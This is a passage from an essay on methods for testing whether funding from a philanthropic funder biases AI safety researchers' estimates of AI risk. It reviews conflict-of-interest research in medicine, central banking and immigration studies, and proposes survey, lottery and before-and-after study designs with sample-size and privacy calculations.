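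Coders would need clear rules for separating risk estimates from recommendations. Wang and colleagues used two scales, one for the drug's danger and one for whether doctors should keep prescribing it, because an author can think a drug is risky and still recommend it. AI researchers can likewise think extinction is unlikely and still want far more safety research. If coders counted support for safety research as a high risk estimate, most grantees would appear to give high estimates whatever they thought about extinction.

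Blinding coders would be harder in AI safety than in medicine, because the field is small and a coder who knows it well enough to understand the articles will recognise some authors even with their names removed. An AI model could code thousands of articles cheaply, but it may have seen them with their authors' names during training. Researchers can check the blinding by asking each coder afterwards to guess every author's funder. If the guesses are no better than chance, the blinding worked.

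Stelfox and colleagues identified financial ties by asking the authors. Wang and colleagues read the disclosure statement in each article, then checked the authors' other publications within two years, and finally searched the internet. Reading only the statements would have missed the ties in 21 of the 90 articles by authors with ties, including three that stated there was no conflict. Putting people with ties in the "no ties" group usually makes the groups look more alike than they are.

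The same could easily happen in AI safety, so the funder's published grants would be a better starting point than asking people. Wang and colleagues also regret that they couldn't measure how much money each author received, which is another reason to record AI researchers' funding as a proportion.

### Central banks that study their own policy

Central banks are a closer comparison for a philanthropic funder than drug companies are, because a central bank has a reputation to protect but no product to sell.

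After the 2008 financial crisis, several central banks created money to buy large amounts of government bonds and other assets, a policy known as quantitative easing (QE). The policy was meant to raise output and inflation, and economists, including some at the central banks that carried it out, have tried to estimate its effects. Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2021), in *Fifty shades of QE*, compared papers by central bank economists with papers by academics and found that the central bank papers report larger effects on both output and inflation. Their estimated effects on output are also more significant, both statistically and economically, and their abstracts use more positive language.

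Central bank researchers who report larger effects of quantitative easing (QE) on output also have better careers afterwards. This suggests a motive to report large effects, but there are other possible explanations. Managers might reward findings that make the bank look good, or they might sincerely believe that QE works well and therefore think that research finding large effects is better. In either case, researchers who find large effects would advance even if nobody changed a result to please a manager. Cardiology changed in a similar way when drug companies backed the researchers whose methods they liked.

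Fabo and colleagues also surveyed the central banks and found that management is substantially involved in producing research. It would be easy to ask AI safety organisations similar questions, such as whether their funders see drafts before publication, suggest topics or comment on conclusions. The answers wouldn't show whether anyone's estimate had changed, but pressure is more plausible if a grantmaker reads the draft than if nobody at the funder knows the paper exists.

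Fabo and colleagues could compare the two groups directly because both were estimating much the same thing, the effect of QE on the economy. In the drug studies, a coder had to decide what counted as "favourable". A study of AI researchers could also compare groups directly, using their estimates of the year by which HLMI has a 50% chance of existing.

The study doesn't separate the influence of working at a central bank from selection into the job. Economists who believe in active monetary policy may prefer to work at central banks, and central banks may prefer to hire them. Central bank staff may also know more about how the policy worked, in which case their larger estimates could be more accurate. Academics aren't a neutral baseline, since they might gain more attention by showing that a famous policy failed. The first version of the paper, from 2020, was subtitled "Conflicts of Interest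 in Economic Research". The later subtitle, "Comparing findings of central bankers and academics", better describes what the evidence can support.

Weale and Wieladek (2023), in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, object to the use of ordinary least-squares regression, which they fear may distort the comparison. Fabo and colleagues (2023) defended their result in a paper subtitled "Robust Evidence". In general, least squares gives a lot of weight to extreme values, so a few unusual papers can create or hide a difference between two groups. A few extreme answers can do the same when AI risk estimates are averaged.

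### The same data and different politics

In all these studies, the people who received money from an interested party may already have held different views. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, studied researchers whose views differed but whose funding didn't.

The data came from an earlier experiment in which 158 social scientists, in 71 teams, investigated whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. Before starting, each researcher said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. All the teams received the same survey data, reproduced a published study that had found no effect, and then extended the analysis however they thought best. The organisers promised co-authorship to everyone who finished, so nobody gained by reaching a particular answer.

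The teams produced 1,253 estimates of the change in support for welfare when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. The average estimate was a rise of 1.4 points among the 31 teams that favoured immigration, a fall of 0.8 points among the 31 moderate teams, and a fall of 1.9 points among the 9 teams that opposed immigration.

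The gap of 3.3 points between the first and last groups is small compared with the spread of the estimates. The gap grew to 8.5 points when Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the researchers' disciplines, experience and team size. By their calculation, five choices about how to analyse the data account for about two-thirds of the adjusted gap. These include which countries to study and whether to measure immigration by how many immigrants live in a country or how many arrive each year. Even so, researchers' politics and all the adjustments together explained only about 7% of the variation in the estimates.

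The organisers of the original experiment had concluded that researchers' characteristics didn't explain their results. Borjas and Breznau think that politics affected the results through the choice of statistical model, and that the organisers missed this because they controlled for that choice. Someone who compared AI researchers while controlling for their forecasting methods could make the same mistake.

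The adjusted result may not hold up. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the numbers but argue that they depend on a coding error. Borjas and Breznau compared teams within categories of discipline, so a team that is alone in its category drops out of the estimate. Four teams, with 80 estimates in total, dropped out, and their results went against the hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl put them back, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post about the critique, adds that they tried 84 models and found a significant effect in only three, all very close to the original model.

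Borjas and Breznau deny making a coding error. In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, they maintain that the critique offers no new evidence that would change their conclusions. In a preprint of the reply, they also note that the two critics have re-examined more than ten studies and found all of them fragile. That might show that the critics are biased, or just that they choose to check studies that already look doubtful. Neither possibility affects whether four teams dropped out of the analysis. An effect that depends on how one sorts four of the 71 teams is too fragile to rely on, so the experiment doesn't establish that politics changed the results.

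The study is still a reason not to assume that funding explains a gap between the estimates of grantees and other AI researchers. Prior views can produce a gap between groups with the same funding if Borjas and Breznau are right, and analysts' choices and chance can make it look as though there is one if their critics are right. Competent people with the same data and no money at stake disagreed even about the direction of the effect, and AI researchers who estimate the risk of extinction have far less data to go on.

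Two older experiments that Borjas and Breznau describe are more convincing, because participants were randomly assigned what to read. In one, psychologists reviewed a paper about student activists who had occupied a campus building. The paper had two versions, identical except that one reported better wellbeing among the activists than among other students, and the other reported worse. Left-leaning psychologists rated the paper more highly when it reported better wellbeing. In the other experiment, Norwegian researchers judged a fictitious study's design to be better when its conclusion suited the liberal left.

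Someone could run this experiment in AI safety quite cheaply, without information about anyone's salary. Grantmakers and researchers would each read a report on AI risk and rate its quality. The report would end with an estimate of either 1% or 20%, but the methods and quality of argument would be the same. If grantmakers rated reports higher when the estimate was closer to their own, that would be direct evidence of a preference that could drive funder selection.

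### What a philanthropist wants

The maker of rosiglitazone stood to sell more of the drug if doctors thought it was safe. A philanthropic funder earns nothing from a high estimate of AI risk, and would have good reason to want to know if AI were harmless, because it could then spend the money on other problems. The medical results are therefore a poor guide to how large any effect on grantees would be.

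But a funder can want to be right. It has told the public that the danger is serious and has committed large sums to reducing it. If a convincing argument showed that the risk was one in a million, much of this money could have done more good elsewhere. Some of its staff would also have a personal stake, since their jobs exist because of the AI programme. Central banks have similar reasons to hope that QE worked, and their researchers reported larger effects even though they had no sales to protect. This is some evidence that a non-commercial interest can matter, although it is weaker because selection may explain the result.

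The central bank comparison fits the funder's own staff better than its grantees. Cotra and Carlsmith worked for the funder when they wrote the reports behind its best-known estimates, just as central bank economists work for the institution whose policy they assess. A grantee at a university has a more distant relationship with the funder and may never discuss a draft with anyone there.

The direction of any bias is also less obvious than in medicine. A drug company would presumably welcome a finding that its drug was even safer than it had said, but a philanthropic funder may not welcome a risk estimate far above its own, because that would imply the funder had underestimated the risk. Sorting grantees into "worried" and "not worried", as one might sort authors into supporters and critics of a drug, would therefore miss some of the shift towards the funder's view.

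AI safety researchers could be under more pressure than the doctors in the drug studies in one respect, because a grant may pay a researcher's whole salary. Many of the doctors' financial ties were speaking fees, consulting work or travel, which they could lose without losing their main job. On the other hand, a funder of safety research probably has less to gain from a particular answer than a drug company does. None of these studies can show which difference matters more. To find out, researchers would need to know what people thought before they were funded, or find cases where chance decided who got the money, as in a grant lottery.

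The medical evidence applies more directly to AI companies. A published judgement on whether a company's newest model is safe to release resembles a judgement on rosiglitazone, because it concerns one product whose sales may depend on the answer. Rival companies also have the opposite interest. Researchers could collect such judgements, hide the authors' names and financial ties from the people who classify the judgements, and check whether people funded by the developer rate its model more favourably than people funded by a competitor.

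## Following researchers before and after a funding change

At least four study designs could separate the effect of a grant from the reasons people get grants. Researchers who study science funding have already used several of them, though mostly to measure publications rather than beliefs.

### The same people before and after a grant

In the simplest design, researchers ask people for their risk estimates, wait while some of them win grants, and ask again. AI news will have changed everybody's estimates in the meantime, so the researchers subtract the change among people who didn't get a grant:

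```
effect of funding = (grantees after − grantees before) − (others after − others before)
```

Economists call this "difference in differences". Suppose that future grantees' estimates average 20% at the start and 27% two years later, while the others' go from 8% to 11%. The grantees' average rose by 7 points and the others' by 3, so the estimated effect of funding is 4 points. The calculation removes the initial 12-point gap, whatever caused it.

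Comparing how funded and unfunded researchers' estimates change works only if both groups' estimates would have changed by the same amount without the grants. That is doubtful in AI safety, because people may apply when they are becoming more worried. Someone whose risk estimate rose from 5% to 15% in the year before her grant might have reached 25% without it. With at least two estimates from before the grant, an analyst could check whether the groups' estimates were already diverging.

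*Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (Mancuso and Broström, 2023) used this design to study 931 applicants to the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research between 2011 and 2018. The foundation chose the topic for each of its 21 calls for proposals. Mancuso and Broström measured how closely applicants' papers resembled the text of the call, from five years before it to five years after, and did the same for similar researchers who hadn't applied.

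Applicants' papers moved towards the funder's topic by about 0.12 standard deviations more than non-applicants' papers. But rejected applicants' papers moved about as far as winners' papers, so anyone who compared only those two groups would have concluded that the foundation had no influence.

Writing an application may have given the rejected applicants ideas and contacts that they used even without the grant. Or people may have applied because they were already moving toward that topic. In the published version, *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, Mancuso and Broström (2026) don't claim to have definitively separated the two explanations.

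An AI safety study would therefore need grant winners, rejected applicants and similar people who never applied, because hoping for a grant may already have changed the rejected applicants' estimates. The effects may also be small. For example, a shift of 12% of the standard deviation in risk estimates among attendees of the Summit on Existential Security would be about 3 points.

Other studies of research topics also found modest or temporary effects. Mancuso and Broström cite work by Myers, which found that recipients of targeted grants from the US National Institutes of Health at first published articles close to the funder's topic but drifted away from it a few years later. *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?*, a Research on Research Institute study of Norwegian and Swiss grants, found no clear evidence that targeted grants change what people work on more than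 other grants do. Papers that acknowledged a targeted grant had a more distinctive focus, but the same researchers' wider output shifted less. A study of AI researchers should look at everything they publish, since a report for the funder may not be typical of their views.

However, a funder can openly pay for work on a topic, and a researcher can change topics without changing any belief. These results are therefore more useful for designing such a study than for predicting what it would find.

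### Applicants just above and just below the line

Some public funders score applications and mostly fund those above a cut-off. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off should be nearly alike, so a later difference between them probably comes from the money.

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won one of the NIH's standard research grants with 623 who narrowly missed. Beforehand, the groups did not differ significantly on any of eleven measures, including experience and earlier publications. The grants averaged $1.3 million over five years. Among scientists who kept applying to the NIH, 16.1% of the papers published over the next five years by those who had missed were among the most cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers.

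A near miss also raised the chance of disappearing from the NIH system over the following ten years by 12.6 percentage points. If the people who leave are less worried than those who stay, funding will seem to make people less worried even if it changes nobody's mind. For example, if 12.6% of the near-misses left, and their average risk estimate was 10% when the whole group's was 25%, funding would seem to lower estimates by about 2 percentage points. Wang and colleagues had to rely on grant and publication records, but a survey team could keep contacting people who leave.

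Some applicants below the line also get money later, which makes the two groups more alike. Suppose 90% of applicants just above the line and 30% of those just below it end up with the funder's money. If the groups' average estimates differ by 3 points, the effect on people whose funding depended on the line is 3 ÷ (0.9 − 0.3), or 5 points.

Jacob and Lefgren, in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, studied NIH applications from 1980 to 2000 and found that a standard grant led to only about one extra publication over five years. They suggest this may be partly because researchers who are denied an NIH grant find money elsewhere. AI safety has fewer large donors, so rejection might matter more there. But if most rejected applicants join AI companies, a study of AI safety grants would compare researchers paid by donors with researchers paid by companies, rather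 than funded researchers with unfunded ones.

The bigger obstacle is that the AI safety funder has no public cut-off. Its grantmakers decide case by case, and they may reject a borderline applicant because they disagree with her. To use this design, they would have to record a score for each application before deciding, then let outside researchers contact the applicants who were narrowly accepted or rejected.

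### Grant lotteries

A lottery chooses winners at random, so winners and losers should be alike on average before the funding starts. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has run one since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which pay NZ$150,000 for health research ideas that are risky but potentially transformative. Three panel members vote on each anonymous application. Applications with at least two votes in favour enter the draw, and the council funds them in random order until the money runs out.

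*The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) followed 88 of the applicants for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers, but the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.39. Philip Clarke, one of the researchers, called the results inconclusive but an important proof of concept, according to HERC, the Oxford health economics centre that took part.

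A survey of the same scheme is closer to what AI safety needs, because it asked for opinions. Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020), in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, asked applicants whether a lottery was an acceptable way to award these grants, and whether it would be acceptable for other grants. These are the answers from people who applied between 2013 and 2018:

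| Result of application | Replied | Acceptable for Explorer Grants | Acceptable for other grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won the lottery | 23 of 38 | 78% | 57% |
| Lost the lottery | 5 of 14 | 60% | 0% |
| Rejected by the panel | 48 of 199 | 44% | 25% |

The panel separated the people in the first row from those in the last, so the gap between them may reflect differences that already existed rather than a tendency to approve of a system that paid them. Only the split between winners and losers was random, and just five losers replied. On the question about other grants, 13 of the 23 winners said yes and none of the five losers did. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

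That hints at an effect of winning, but the survey has other problems. Nobody asked applicants for these opinions before the draw, and the council that awards the grants ran the survey. Liu and colleagues also classified repeat applicants by their best result, so persistent applicants, who may like the scheme more, were more likely to count as winners. An AI safety study planned before the draw could avoid all these problems.

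It would also need a bigger lottery. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended small research grants* reports over 1,100 applications in one round, with about 60% usually passing the quality check, which would put about 660 people in a single draw. In AI safety, the most likely candidates for a lottery are small grants, such as the 1,276 that BlueDot Impact had made by November 2026. But a small one-off grant puts little pressure on the recipient, so finding no effect would be weak evidence about renewable grants that pay someone's whole salary, which funders are unlikely to award by lottery.

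Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023) warn in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* that such trials can be slow. They estimate that an example trial, comparing a lottery with a committee by how much the chosen research benefits patients, would take about 17 years. Researchers could measure changes of opinion sooner, within a year or two of the draw.

### When a funder disappears

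When a funder fails for reasons unrelated to its recipients' views, it becomes possible to see whether losing a grant changes their minds, which no funder would test by cancelling grants at random. By the summer of 2022, the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund tied to the FTX cryptocurrency exchange, had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including 76 for AI worth $20 million (*Future Fund June 2022 Update*, 2022). On 10 November 2022 the fund's team resigned and wrote that it would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised (Reynolds, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, 2022).

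The fund collapsed for reasons unrelated to its grantees' views on AI, so its collapse was fairly close to an experiment. If grantees had been adjusting their estimates to please the fund, some of those estimates should have moved back afterwards, relative to those of similar people with other donors.

The results are harder to interpret because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks later, on 30 November, giving almost everybody in the field a reason to change their mind that winter. A comparison group would remove this effect only if it reacted to ChatGPT in the same way as the researchers whose funding changed.

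The FTX grantees could also apply to Open Philanthropy for funding. *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* invited applications from people who had never received their FTX money, and from those who had received it but wanted to set it aside to give back. Open Philanthropy expected its standards to rise and warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction of the applications. It eventually gave $753,162 to help individual FTX grantees with career transitions, in addition to grants to organisations.

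Many stranded grantees therefore suddenly needed a new donor, which may have put them under more pressure than before. It may be more useful to test whether those who applied to Open Philanthropy then shifted their estimates towards its published ones, while those who found money elsewhere did not.

No published study appears to have tracked FTX grantees' estimates of AI risk or timelines through the company's collapse. The closest data come from Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results*. Its annual survey of effective altruists was already running when FTX failed, and in December it added questions about the crisis. The 1,312 people who answered them rated their satisfaction with the community, on average, about half a point lower than they remembered it being at the start of November. They trusted Open Philanthropy more than they trusted the Centre for Effective Altruism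 or 80,000 Hours. Trust in all three was slightly lower in a later survey, reported in Rethink Priorities' *Updates on community health survey results*.

Neither write-up compares people who had FTX grants with people who didn't, and neither reports estimates of AI risk. But the first survey shows how a study could measure the effect of such an event. Some people had answered before the crisis, so Rethink Priorities could check later respondents' memories of how satisfied they had been against what others had said at the time, and it found that satisfaction had fallen. Comparing earlier and later respondents isn't the same as following individuals, since more engaged people tend to answer earlier, but satisfaction fell at every level of engagement. An annual survey of AI researchers would have a baseline the next time a big donor failed or withdrew.

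Someone could still attempt the FTX study from public sources. A surviving list, *ftx grants*, gives each grant's recipient, date and amount, and some recipients had published forecasts before the collapse. But the sample would be small even if each of the 76 AI grants supplied one person with estimates from before and after the collapse, and most recipients probably never published a numerical estimate.

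### Separating persuasion from pressure

All four designs estimate the total effect of funding. If estimates rise after a grant, the grantees may have learned something or may be trying to please someone. Three additions to the questionnaire would help distinguish these explanations.

The first is to randomly assign respondents to answer anonymously or by name. Everyone would agree beforehand to accept either assignment, so that people who dislike publicity don't drop out of only one group. The survey team would then tell half of them that their estimates will appear online under their names.

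People might tone down their public estimates for audiences other than the funder, so the researchers would need to make the same comparison among people the funder doesn't pay. Suppose grantees average 30% anonymously and 21% by name, while safety researchers outside the network average 28% and 24%. The grantees lower their estimates by 9 points in public and the others by 4. The extra 5 points would be evidence of pressure on grantees. Since pressure can also push estimates up, the researchers should check whether grantees' named answers are closer to the funder's number than their anonymous answers are.

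The second addition is a set of control questions on which the funder has no known view, such as the chance of a magnitude 9 earthquake by 2050 or the year in which a fusion plant will first sell electricity. If grantees' estimates are 10 percentage points higher than other people's for AI risk and 8 points higher for unrelated disasters, most of the AI gap probably reflects a general habit of giving high numbers. Pandemics would be a poor control because the funder also pays for biosecurity work.

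Control questions about earthquakes can't rule out shared exposure, because reading about AI wouldn't change anyone's answers to them. Some of the controls should therefore be about AI, on topics that the field discusses but the funder has taken no position on. If grantees agree with unfunded colleagues on these questions and differ only where the funder has taken a position, shared exposure becomes a less likely explanation. Such questions are hard to find, because grantees may know the unpublished views of the funder's staff.

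The third addition is to ask respondents for two estimates, one based on their own reasoning and one that also takes into account what other people believe. A commenter on Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey suggested this and predicted that the second set of answers would be closer together.

A grantee might say that her own reasoning points to 50%, but she ends up at 20% because people she respects are less worried. If the funder's arguments had persuaded her, we would expect her first number to have moved too. If grantees are unusually close to the funder only on the second number, they are probably deferring to somebody, and a follow-up question could ask to whom. A grantee may defer because she thinks the funder's staff know more than she does, rather than because she feels pressure. So the two estimates are most informative when combined with the random split between named and anonymous answers.

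### A study that could be run now

A lottery or a cut-off would need the funder's cooperation, and nobody can schedule the collapse of a donor. A repeated survey is more practical. It could work like this:

1. **Find a sponsor outside the network.** The money should come from neither the funder, its grantees nor an AI company. A national science agency or a university's own research budget would do. The sponsor should have no say over the questions or over whether the results appear.
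2. **Build the sample from records.** For grantees, the team starts with the funder's published grants and works out who was employed on them and when. For general machine learning researchers, it draws names at random from authors at the six venues that AI Impacts uses. Safety researchers outside the network come from company teams, government institutes and the authors of safety papers.
3. **Invite rejected applicants.** The funder could forward a sealed invitation to everyone who has applied in the past few years, without learning who responds. If it refuses, the study can go ahead without this group, but can't then separate the effect of winning from the effect of applying.
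4. **Use the same wording for everyone.** All groups get the same questions in the same weeks. The risk question gives a deadline and asks about extinction and permanent disempowerment separately, and the timeline question uses one definition and one format.
5. **Ask the funder's staff too.** They answer the same questions at the same time, which gives a current benchmark. Grantees also guess what the staff will say.
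6. **Take funding histories from records.** For each person and year, the team records what share of their pay came from the funder, including scholarships and money that arrived through other organisations. Respondents can correct mistakes, but the records come first.
7. **Collect old forecasts.** Papers, interviews and forecasting sites contain dated estimates from before some people had grants. Two people who don't know the funding histories decide which statements count. Those who publish forecasts may be unusual, so the old forecasts should supplement the survey and not replace it.
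8. **Fix the analysis in advance.** Before seeing any answers, the team publishes its main outcome, how it will treat extreme values and "never", and which results would count as evidence of pressure. Stafford and colleagues consider declaring the outcome in advance as important as randomisation.
9. **Repeat it every year.** The team keeps contacting people who change jobs or leave the field. After the first year, anyone who starts or loses a grant has a baseline.

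The average distance from the funder's estimate would be a good main outcome, but the team should report average risk estimates as well, since most readers will look for those first.

Some people will decline because they distrust surveys about extinction. If the invitation doesn't mention AI risk and the survey opens with a short page of control questions, the survey team could at least check whether people who stop at the risk questions differ from those who continue.

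### How many people it would take

A rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each of two equal groups for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference, at the usual 5% level of significance:

```
people per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation)² ÷ (difference)²
```

The Summit attendees' risk estimates had a standard deviation of 24 points, so detecting a 10-point difference would take about 92 people per group (16 × 576 ÷ 100), and a 5-point difference about 370. In their example, Stafford and colleagues calculated a similar figure of 132 per group for a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, with a stricter requirement of 90% power.

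These numbers hold only if the answers are independent, but colleagues often think alike. If the sample has ten people from each organisation and estimates within an organisation correlate at 0.1, the team needs 1.9 times as many answers, or about 175 and 700 per group.

There may be too few grantees to get 700 answers. The funder committed $351 million to AI safety and security in 2025. If all of it paid for people, at a guessed cost of $300,000 per person per year, it would support about 1,200 jobs. At the 38% response rate of Bensinger's survey, getting 175 answers would take about 460 invitations, which seems feasible. Getting 700 would take over 1,800, which is probably more than the number of grantees. So one survey could detect a 10-point difference but would probably miss a 5-point one.

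Comparing grantees with a very large group of general researchers would roughly halve the number of grantees needed, because the larger group's average would have almost no sampling error. But the difference between the groups would also reflect all the self-selection into AI safety, so a precise estimate of it would be less useful.

Following the same people requires a smaller sample, because much of the variation between them is stable. If the correlation between a person's estimates a year or two apart is 0.8 (another guess), the changes vary much less than the estimates do, and the team would need only 40% as many people. That is about 37 per group for a 10-point effect and 147 for a 5-point effect, before allowing for similarity between colleagues. The sample would then be limited by how many people start a grant between surveys. Training programmes could supply many of them, since MATS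 alone takes around 100 people per cohort.

The test of named against anonymous answers needs a much larger sample because it compares two differences, each with its own error. Finding a 10-point effect would take about 184 people in each of four groups, or nearly 740 in total. A single survey could detect only severe pressure this way. Pooling several years of answers would help if new people keep joining.

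### Protecting the people who answer

Only two people in Bensinger's published spreadsheet listed the Center for Human-Compatible AI or UC Berkeley as their employer, so a colleague could probably guess who gave which answer. Grant records make identifying people easier, because anyone can match a first grant of $35,000 in July 2022 to a name on a public list.

The risk could also bias the results. If grantees suspect that the funder could work out who said what, they will be as careful in the "anonymous" group as in the named one, and the comparison will not show the pressure it is meant to detect.

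To help protect respondents' identities, a university data service could hold the names, add the funding histories and then delete the names from the research file, keeping a separate key for later surveys. Outside researchers could check the analysis by submitting code, without seeing individual answers. The team would publish results only for broad categories, such as "more than half of income from the funder", and only for groups of at least ten.

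To protect people who don't trust the data service either, each respondent's own computer can add a random number, drawn from a known distribution with an average of zero, to their estimate before sending it. Someone whose true answer is 60% might send 38% or 85%, so nobody who saw the number could be sure of her true answer. The random numbers roughly cancel out across a group, so the group's average is still accurate. Adding random numbers with a standard deviation of 20 points raises the number of people needed to detect a 10-point difference from 92 to about 156 per group.

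Adding noise to the answers works for group averages but not directly for measuring distance from the funder's estimate, because the noise makes everyone look further away. The team could offer this option to people who would otherwise refuse, and analyse their answers separately.
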